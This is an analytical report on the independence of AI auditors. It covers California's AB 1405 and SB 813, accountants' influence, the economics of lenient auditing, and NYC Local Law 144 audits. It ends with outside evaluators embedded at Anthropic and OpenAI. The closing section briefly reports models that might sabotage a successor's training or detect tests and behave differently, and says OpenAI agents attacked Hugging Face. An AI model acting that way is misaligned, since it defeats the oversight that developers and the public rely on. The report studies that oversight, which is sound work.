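| Former staff of the auditee | No audit if the auditee employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | The 12-month bar applies only if the person's old job materially involved the subject of the audit |
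| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |
| False statements | Explicit ban on knowingly misrepresenting something material | No separate ban; a general duty of objective and impartial judgement |
| Written procedure | Detailed enough for an outsider to assess whether audits follow recognised standards | Must refer to any standards the auditor applies |
| Complaints | The agency passes them to other agencies where necessary | The agency may also investigate, and may remove an auditor from the register |

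The bill introduced in February 2025 already included a ban on auditors joining a company they audit. That spring, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) proposed amendments to restrict the "revolving door" further, and the bill gained a ban on auditing a recent employer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described the two bans as a way to prevent possible collusion.

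The Senate removed the first of them on 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes, so an auditor can now ask an auditee for a job within days of signing its audit report. The Assembly's summary of the Senate's changes mentions the later start date, the special treatment of accountants and the new investigative powers, but not the removal of the ban.

The official analyses give no reason for dropping the cooling-off period. Legislators may have dropped it because California law strongly protects people's freedom to change jobs, and the earlier drafts had to override that law expressly. The ban was also badly drafted. It applied to an "AI auditor", which could be a company, and it was unclear whether it covered every employee who had worked on the audit. Legislators could have fixed that by referring to individuals, as they did in the rule on job talks. The agency can still adopt further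 independence standards, so it could try to bring back a cooling-off period by regulation.

The August changes were partly a retreat, but they also added the ban on auditing one's own work and gave the agency some power to enforce the rules. The surviving rules mostly cover ties that exist before or during an audit. They do little about what an auditor hopes to gain from the auditee afterwards, including the next contract. The law also doesn't limit how many years a firm may keep the same client.

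### What the accountants won

The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, objected to AB 1405 in 2025. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes the board's prediction that the bill would create inconsistencies in who performed audits and how. The board also feared that two regulators would oversee the same people, at extra cost. An accountant who audited AI would have answered to the Government Operations Agency for that work and to the board for everything else.

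In *California Counts on California CPAs* (2026), CalCPA, the accountants' professional society, made a broader claim. It told legislators that the state already had a way of creating trust in AI and didn't need a new one. Certified public accountants (CPAs) have licences, independence rules, professional standards and a regulator, and CalCPA presented this framework as ready to use for AI. It asked legislators to avoid relying on providers without comparable safeguards and to move slowly while standards matured. Delay suits accountants fairly well because they have plenty of other work, while a small specialist firm may need the new market to survive.

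The final law gives accountants part of what they wanted. Licensed accountants still have to register, but the law treats those who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules. It also treats them as meeting its rules on report contents, as long as their reports address the required subjects. If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The agency itself investigates suspected violations by any other auditor.

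The wording of both bills also moved towards accounting. The July 2025 version of AB 1405 covered any audit of an AI system or model that a state statute required. The final version covers "internal controls", the accounting term for procedures an organisation uses to catch errors and misconduct, and similar arrangements. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a similar change to SB 813, under which a minimum standard would cover a system's "operational effectiveness" and the design of internal controls instead of the system's safety, efficacy, reliability and security. The committee attributed the change only to feedback from interested groups, so accountants may not have asked for it. However, the change alters what Abbott would call the diagnosis, because accountants are an obvious choice if the problem is weak controls.

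Abbott would call the result a settlement, and it comes close to the rare outcome of shared full jurisdiction. Accountants and other registered auditors may do the same covered audits, but they follow different rules and answer to different bodies. Accountants didn't get to exclude their rivals, but they don't have to follow the new rules themselves.

It is hard to tell which group will be under more pressure to stay independent. An accountant who bends a judgement risks losing a licence that their whole career may depend on, while a data scientist removed from the register could still do other work. But the accountancy board would have to judge audits in a field where it has little experience. A company may also be able to choose the set of rules it finds more comfortable. So far the settlement is only a legal one and, like the American lawyers' treaties, may have little to do with who does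 the work.

### Expert auditors whom nobody has to hire

SB 813 adds a second level above registration. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set out how an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the right ways to measure them. Firms, universities and non-profits can all qualify. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text.

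Unlike ordinary registration, designation requires the agency to judge an applicant's competence. Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise and whether they manage conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a misleading report, a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

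An independent verification organization (IVO) must not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The IVO may accept the company's money at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. A developer could pay an IVO a flat $500,000 for an assessment but couldn't promise a $100,000 bonus for a favorable one. If the IVO wrote a harsh report, the developer could pay the full fee and hire a different IVO the next year.

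IVOs must report annually to the agency and the legislature on funding changes that affect their independence. These reports might reveal that an organisation has come to rely on one developer, but readers would need to know what share of its income comes from each client to judge the danger. The first report is due no sooner than a year after designation.

Companies that may be audited will also help shape the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know things about current models that few outsiders do. Rival companies may also check one another's attempts to bend the criteria, but all of them would benefit from cheap, undemanding assessments.

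Earlier drafts of SB 813 were more ambitious. The June 2026 version would have created a commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a more advanced one for safety. The president of the accountancy board, or a deputy, would have had a seat. A July amendment reassigned that seat to a practising accountant appointed by the governor. Legislators later removed the commission from the bill. The final law requires the agency to align its criteria, where practicable, with existing professional standards for audit and assurance, which leaves accountants some influence.

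The law doesn't require anybody to hire an IVO. A 2025 version would have given developers a strong reason to hire one, because a certified developer facing a lawsuit would have started with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and says it carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI.

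Demand will therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as cautious customers, insurers or another law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of one such law, under which a federal centre would license IVOs and large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year. If Congress passed something similar, organisations that California had already designated would have a head start. Until then, a reputation for severity is unlikely to help an IVO attract customers, because they don't have to hire one.

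### Rival proofs of expertise

California's laws leave the market open to several occupations, and each offers buyers a different reason to believe that it can do the job.

Accountants offer a licence and a method called attestation, in which they examine somebody else's claim against a set of criteria and report whether it holds up. They already use it to report on companies' computer security, often with technical specialists doing much of the testing. Its weakness is that it can't begin without suitable criteria. If a developer claims that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, an accountant can check that the tests took place and that someone senior approved the results, but accounting provides no way to judge whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. Consulting firms offer broader technical staff and experience with large organisations, but their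 consultants usually have no equivalent licence to lose.

Privacy and IT-audit associations certify individuals. In its 2025 analysis of AB 1405, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited certificates from the Institute of Internal Auditors and the Information Systems Audit and Control Association (ISACA) as signs that a trained workforce could develop. Certificate holders know how to trace a decision through a company's records and identify who was responsible for it. Many of them work inside the organisations they check, so a certificate can qualify someone to prepare a company for its audit as much as to conduct one.

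The same analysis names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl as firms that already audit AI, and attributes the growth of this market largely to New York City's law on hiring tools. The firms' evidence of competence is their experience with a particular kind of test. A firm that has measured bias in dozens of hiring systems has good grounds to say it can measure bias in another, but weaker grounds to say it can assess whether a model could escape its developer's control.

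Security testers prove their expertise by breaking systems. A tester who gets a model to reveal how to make a nerve agent has shown skill more clearly than any certificate could, and the company can repeat the attack to confirm it. But this proof works only when the tester succeeds. A buyer who receives a report of no serious findings can't easily tell whether the system is secure or the tester is mediocre.

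Non-profit evaluators use published work to show that they are competent to audit AI. METR and similar organisations describe their methods and results in enough detail for other researchers to criticise them, and their staff include people who have built or studied frontier models. METR also refuses money from AI companies, though critics have raised its social ties to them. These organisations are probably the best placed to judge what a new model can do. But they need access to new models to keep producing the work that shows their competence, whereas an accountant keeps the licence when a client leaves. A developer that refuses access therefore weakens the evaluator's claim to expertise as well as preventing one evaluation.

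### The question decides who answers it

An audit law has to specify what the auditor should find out, and that choice can decide who gets the work even if the law names no occupation. Under SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is also the name of the rules American accountants follow when they audit financial statements. A non-profit evaluator could do the work, but it would be more familiar to an accounting firm.

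Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a different job in a June 2026 essay. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and have them publish their disagreements. Very few accountants could do this work without hiring people who evaluate AI.

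The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society. Recommendation algorithms are often a main source of those risks, so the audit is partly an audit of AI.

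The Act requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management and technical matters, and proven objectivity, but it doesn't require a particular licence. Its independence rules are stricter than California's in some ways. An auditor can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It also can't have audited the company for more than ten years in a row. As in California, its fee can't depend on the result.

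In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann predicted that traditional auditing firms were likely to dominate this emerging market. They warned that these firms would standardise the work, and that short deadlines and layers of subcontractors could displace the more ambitious methods researchers had developed. The first published reports, in late 2024, largely confirmed the prediction about who would get the work. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, with EY auditing both Google and Meta, though X used FTI Consulting and Wikipedia used Holistic AI.

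Several of those first reports found that a platform had failed to meet particular duties, which is some evidence that auditors don't always approve the companies that pay them. The reports don't show how many failings the auditors missed or understated. The platforms also knew that the European Commission could investigate them itself. In December 2025, one such investigation led the Commission to fine X €120 million for breaking the Act. An auditor who overlooks an obvious problem therefore risks embarrassment if the regulator finds it. California's auditors have less reason to fear this while their reports can stay private.

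The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for something closer to Amodei's proposal. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test models that could pose very large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and good information security. A specialist in biological weapons who has tested several models would qualify much more easily than someone with thirty years' experience auditing company accounts.

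The code lets a developer skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the developer has searched early, for instance through a public call, and failed to find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer runs this search itself, and because there are so few specialists in frontier assessment, the second exception could matter a good deal.

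## What independence means, and how dependence bends judgement

California's new laws require an AI auditor to be independent of the company it audits, but let that company choose and pay the auditor. Whether an auditor can be independent under these terms depends on what independence means and how strongly money, access and ambition affect an auditor's judgement.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

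An auditor is independent in fact if the auditee's interests don't bend the auditor's judgement. It is independent in appearance if an outsider who knew its ties to the auditee would see no reason to doubt that judgement. American auditing standards call the first "independence in mental attitude". The essay *Auditor Independence* explains that the standards mean the impartiality of a judge, so an auditor doesn't have to act like a prosecutor to be independent.

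Being independent and appearing independent don't always go together. Suppose an evaluator's sister works for an AI company, and the evaluator reports a serious flaw in its newest model anyway. The evaluator was independent in fact but didn't look it. A colleague with no ties to the company would look independent, but might tone down the same finding in the hope of a job there.

Nobody can inspect a mental attitude, so laws mostly regulate appearances by banning ties that would worry an outsider. Appearances also matter in themselves, because a hospital that can't examine a diagnostic tool can't examine the auditor's reasoning either, and has to judge the auditor mostly by appearances. But strict rules about ties can exclude the people who know most. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, and former staff of private companies can't always sell theirs at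 short notice. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and the rest of the team disclose any stakes they have.

### Five things an auditor may or may not control

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors' independence on a scale, whereas professional codes tend to treat it as something an auditor either has or lacks. At the lowest grade, a company reviews itself. Next comes review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the company pays, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today. At the highest grade, someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce a right of access. The scale is better than a plain yes or no, but its top grade requires both outside payment and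 enforceable access, and many auditors have only one. It is more useful to ask separately about an auditor's income, access, scope and method, publication, and future career.

METR takes no fees from AI companies, so it loses no income if it writes a harsh report, but it still needs a developer's permission to test the next unreleased model. An accounting firm often has a contract that lets it read internal records and interview staff, but the client pays for the work.

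Access also comes in degrees. An evaluator who can send a model unlimited questions may still be unable to tell how dangerous it would be if its safeguards failed, because testing that usually requires a version without them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to receive such versions, along with incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. If a company refuses without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow. That would make it harder for a company to hide a problem during an audit, but it wouldn't help an evaluator whom the company doesn't invite back.

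Scope and method determine which problems an auditor can find. The seller of the imaginary hiring system could give an auditor full access and a generous fee, but ask only how the system treats men and women. The auditor could then answer honestly without learning that the system marks down disabled applicants or is bad at picking employees. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of similar narrowness, saying their focus on fairness drew attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the products worked.

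Auditors can also depend on the auditee through their AI tools. If an auditor uses copies of the auditee's own model to read its logs, the copies are likely to miss what the model missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling to show how little extra copies help. If *n* reviewers make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two.

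An auditor with full access can still lose control of its findings. Raji and colleagues cite an audit of HireVue by the consulting company ORCAA. HireVue managed the publication, and conflicting accounts of the results followed. Academics who test public products, by contrast, are free to publish but have no confidential access.

A career is the hardest of the five to protect, because the tie may exist only in the person's mind. A government tester has a public salary and may have good access, but the best-paid jobs for people with the same skills are at the companies whose models the tester examines. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. But they recognise that the field is very small and that a long gap could shut out people it needs. In that case, they suggest that someone who recently left an AI company could work on a narrow technical part of an audit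 under a different lead auditor.

### When silence pays

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave the classic account of what an auditor gains and risks by pleasing a client. Once an auditor has spent time and money learning a client's business, it can do the work more cheaply than a newcomer. Each existing client is therefore worth some future profit, which the auditor loses if the client leaves. But an auditor caught covering up for one client may lose the profit it expects from all the others.

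A short calculation sets these against each other. Suppose an auditor has found something bad and looks only to its own interest. Let L be what it loses by angering the client, p the chance that somebody discovers its silence, and S the loss it would then suffer. It reports the bad news when

p × S > L

In an invented example, the client brings in $1 million of profit a year and the auditor expects to keep it for four more years, so L is $4 million. The auditor has five other clients worth the same amount, all of whom would leave after a scandal, so S is $20 million. If p is 10%, the expected penalty for silence is $2 million. The auditor would lose $4 million by being honest, so staying silent is more profitable.

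The result would reverse if p rose above 20%, S rose above $40 million, or L fell below $2 million, with the other two numbers unchanged. Proposed remedies change different numbers. Inspecting auditors' work mainly raises p, lawsuits and the loss of a licence raise S, and having somebody other than the auditee choose the auditor lowers L.

For an evaluator that takes no fees, L is mostly the loss of access. This loss is harder to put in dollars, but an organisation that exists to test frontier models may value access to them more than an accounting firm values any one client.

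DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent, because they have more business with other clients to lose. In the example, each additional client adds $4 million to S. Honesty and dishonesty are equally profitable when the firm has ten other clients, and honesty becomes more profitable when it has eleven. Each of the firm's twelve clients then supplies about 8% of its business.

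The same reasoning is behind limits on how much income an auditor may draw from one client. Brundage and colleagues say that in other fields, concern typically starts when a client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They want frontier AI auditors to avoid heavy dependence on a single client too, but think the limit may have to be higher because there are so few frontier companies. The calculation in the table gives a rough idea of the downside of a higher limit. It assumes that all clients are equally valuable and that all the others would leave after a scandal.

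| Largest share of income allowed from one client | Fewest clients the auditor can have | Chance of discovery above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11% |
| 15% | 7 | 17% |
| 25% | 4 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | No chance is high enough |

An auditor with four frontier developers as clients would need to believe that outsiders had more than a one-in-three chance of catching it. That seems optimistic while reports are confidential and few people could repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can stay under a limit by taking clients outside frontier AI or doing other kinds of work. This helps only if those other customers would also leave after a scandal.

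Even when a client supplies a very low share of a firm's income, the firm's independence isn't guaranteed. Enron supplied only around 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, so the firm would easily have passed a 10% test. But particular people in a firm make these judgements, and one client can be most of a partner's career. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) gives another example. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand failed to notice that Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores, had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. Investors who successfully sued the firm argued that the partner in charge was eager for business because he had sold too few of the firm's services to qualify for extra profit-sharing. He went on to sell services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. For him, L could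 have been very large even though the firm had many other clients.

### Bias that nobody chooses

The calculation assumes that an auditor who keeps quiet knows the truth and chooses silence after weighing the consequences. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein thought this was rare. They believed that bias usually enters earlier, while auditors are interpreting the evidence, and that auditors then sincerely believe what they report.

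They based this on experiments with a mock lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Researchers gave all participants the same file of depositions, police reports and medical reports, and told each to act for either the plaintiff or the defendant. Before negotiating, participants had to predict what a judge had awarded after reading the file. The other side would never see the prediction and it couldn't affect the award, so nobody had a reason to misstate it. Plaintiffs still predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did.

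The bias was hard to remove. Paying people for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay for the other side. When the researchers explained the bias in detail, participants expected their opponents to suffer from it but not themselves. But assigning the roles after people had read the file greatly reduced the gap between the two sides. People seem to have read the evidence differently once they knew whose side they were on, and an auditor normally knows who the client is from the first day.

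In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounting treatment was acceptable. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the treatments, compared with 21% among those who imagined working for the investor.

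The difference is modest and comes from hypothetical cases, and the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. But the manipulation was very weak. There was no real client, nobody had to justify an answer, and the only thing that varied was a single line about who was paying. The auditors also had reason to be on guard, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse.

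In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people around two Pittsburgh universities and divided them into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. The agents advised their clients and also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a small cash bonus if their estimate was close to $14 million, the figure a panel of eight professors had settled on. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

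The agents knew their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were.

The researchers also varied how the agents earned their money. Some had a flat fee, some took a share of the client's gains, and some hoped the client would reward them with more business afterwards. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates, but that is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because there were only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay. It is more telling that the agents on flat fees were biased even though they gained nothing by favouring their clients. California's law on expert auditors and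 the EU's Digital Services Act both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a flat fee may still leave much of the bias in place.

Unintended bias limits what penalties can do. An auditor who sincerely thinks a flaw is minor doesn't believe it is withholding anything, so the expected penalty of p × S hardly affects its decision. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein advised America's securities regulator to remove conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training and stronger sanctions.

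This claim goes further than the experimental evidence. No participant risked losing a licence, and a threat that serious might make auditors collect more evidence or ask a sceptical colleague to read the draft. But the experiments give a good reason not to rely on punishment alone, especially when it is distant and unlikely.

Frontier evaluation has most of the features that Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein thought made the bias worse. Evaluators know the people whose launch they might delay, but not the people a dangerous model might hurt. An angry developer can respond within days, while the harm from a missed danger may take years to appear. The standards are vague enough that evaluators can honestly interpret the same result in several ways. Evaluators also work with the same developer on successive models, so they can get used to small concessions, such as a shorter testing period for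 one release and a narrower set of tests for the next. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

### Garages, credit ratings and reputation

Experiments can't show how much leniency there is in a real market. Car emissions tests offer unusually good evidence of it because they produce millions of comparable results. New York State lets private garages do the testing at a fixed price, so a garage can't win customers by charging less, but it can pass their cars and hope for profitable repair work later.

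*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose car had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Garages with more rivals within about two city blocks passed more cars, even after allowing for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, each additional rival meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

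To check whether nearby garages had simply learned tricks from one another, the researchers looked at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. Those garages did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. New garages, which needed customers most, responded to competition more than established ones did.

All these garages had licences, and the state inspected each one at least once a year. In 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109, together equal to about 1.5% of the number of garages in the study. So p and S were both well above zero, yet competition still made garages more lenient. A separate study, Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when the state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

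Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary of the study, ratings rose and became less accurate. The agencies' behaviour was legal, and it suggests that sophisticated financial firms respond to competition much as garages do.

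These findings bear on a common proposal for AI, which is to have a large and varied pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want this partly to encourage better methods and partly so that the field doesn't depend on a few organisations. Those are good reasons, but as long as the auditee chooses the auditor, a larger pool also makes it easier to shop for a lenient one. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the auditee to be lenient so that they are chosen again, but also to be more flexible than public bodies.

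Many economists would answer that reputation keeps auditors honest. Investors doubt accounts signed by a discredited firm, so companies avoid that firm, as Andersen's clients did in 2002. Some evidence from accounting supports this view. If dependence on fees made auditors lenient, they should be most lenient with clients that are large for their local office. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies that found auditors reported more conservatively on those clients. This may be because a large client's failure would do more damage to the auditor's reputation and probably attract more lawsuits.

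Studies of audit fees are harder to interpret. Researchers predict what an audit should cost from the size and complexity of the client, then ask whether auditors who earn more than that do worse work. An unusually high fee might mean that the auditor has a lot of income to lose, or that the audit was difficult and the auditor worked hard. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) argues that these extra fees reflect at least two things, characteristics of the auditor, such as its reputation, and characteristics of the particular job. These may relate differently to the quality of the accounts, which could help explain why the studies disagree.

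A car owner wants to pass the emissions test and doesn't mind which garage grants the pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage, so a garage has little to lose by being lenient. A company that wants to borrow money needs an auditor whom lenders believe, so an accountant known for leniency can lose clients. AI auditors therefore have a reason to protect a reputation for strictness if customers, insurers or investors read their reports and value a strict auditor's approval more. If a company needs a report only to satisfy a legal requirement, its auditor has little more reason to be strict than the garage does.

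### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144, New York City's rule on bias audits of hiring tools, is the best available test of that second situation in AI. Employers must get a new audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The city's rules bar anyone from auditing a tool if they helped to build, sell or use it, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

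The law also sets most of the method. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants whom the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. The imaginary hiring system from the first section selected 24% of women and 30% of men, which gives a ratio of 0.8. American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

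For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. The reports covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to handle job applications. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024) that employers have a lot of latitude in deciding whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

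At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found. Auditors picked by the companies were therefore willing to report unflattering numbers, perhaps because the law specifies what they must calculate and leaves little room to soften the result.

The auditors had more freedom over the data, and their work here was often poor. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked it for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was in question. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, but under a milder one the figure was still 28%. The law lets auditors use invented test data when there is too little real data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator,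 and in another audit every group had exactly the same selection rate, so these results show almost nothing about how the tool treats people.

One auditor went beyond the required numbers and announced whether each tool had "passed". The researchers found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect, and it passed some tools with data missing on the vast majority of applicants. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers who expected a bad report may have dropped the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it, and so had nothing to publish. Published audits alone can't show which explanation is right, because the company controls whether anybody sees the result.

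Several of the law's problems would weaken even an impartial auditor's report. Auditors told other researchers that they had trouble getting the data they needed. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from many companies and may include none from that employer.

Enforcement was weak as well. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's record from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT services company, reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. It also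 reports that the city received two complaints in two years.

Those were failures by employers, so they don't measure how often auditors were dishonest. But a regulator that overlooks most breaches by employers is unlikely to notice that an auditor was too lenient, so p must have been close to zero for New York's auditors. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI has a stake in enforcement because it produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and stricter enforcement would bring it both more clients and more scrutiny.

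## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

New York's hiring auditors often had to rely on the data employers gave them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access, letting them work in company offices and use some of the same tools and records as staff researchers. These evaluators can learn things they couldn't learn by testing a finished product. But they also work alongside people they may have to criticise, and they can stay only as long as the company lets them.

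### How the evaluators got inside

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the version of a model that a company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

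On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported embedding evaluators.

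Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much looser than Amodei's or Altman's, since a company could partner with an evaluator who saw very little.

Evaluators quickly said what they would need. An open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. It sets five conditions:

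1. The AI company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and offers no reward that depends on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
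4. The company can't retaliate against an unflattering report, for instance with a lawsuit, and the evaluator can count on staying funded after writing one.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some signatories would benefit from these conditions through better access and steadier funding. But the letter came out before either company had announced its detailed terms with METR, so it is a fair standard for judging those terms.

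### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, space in the office and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

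METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. However, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories.

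Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is commercial. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

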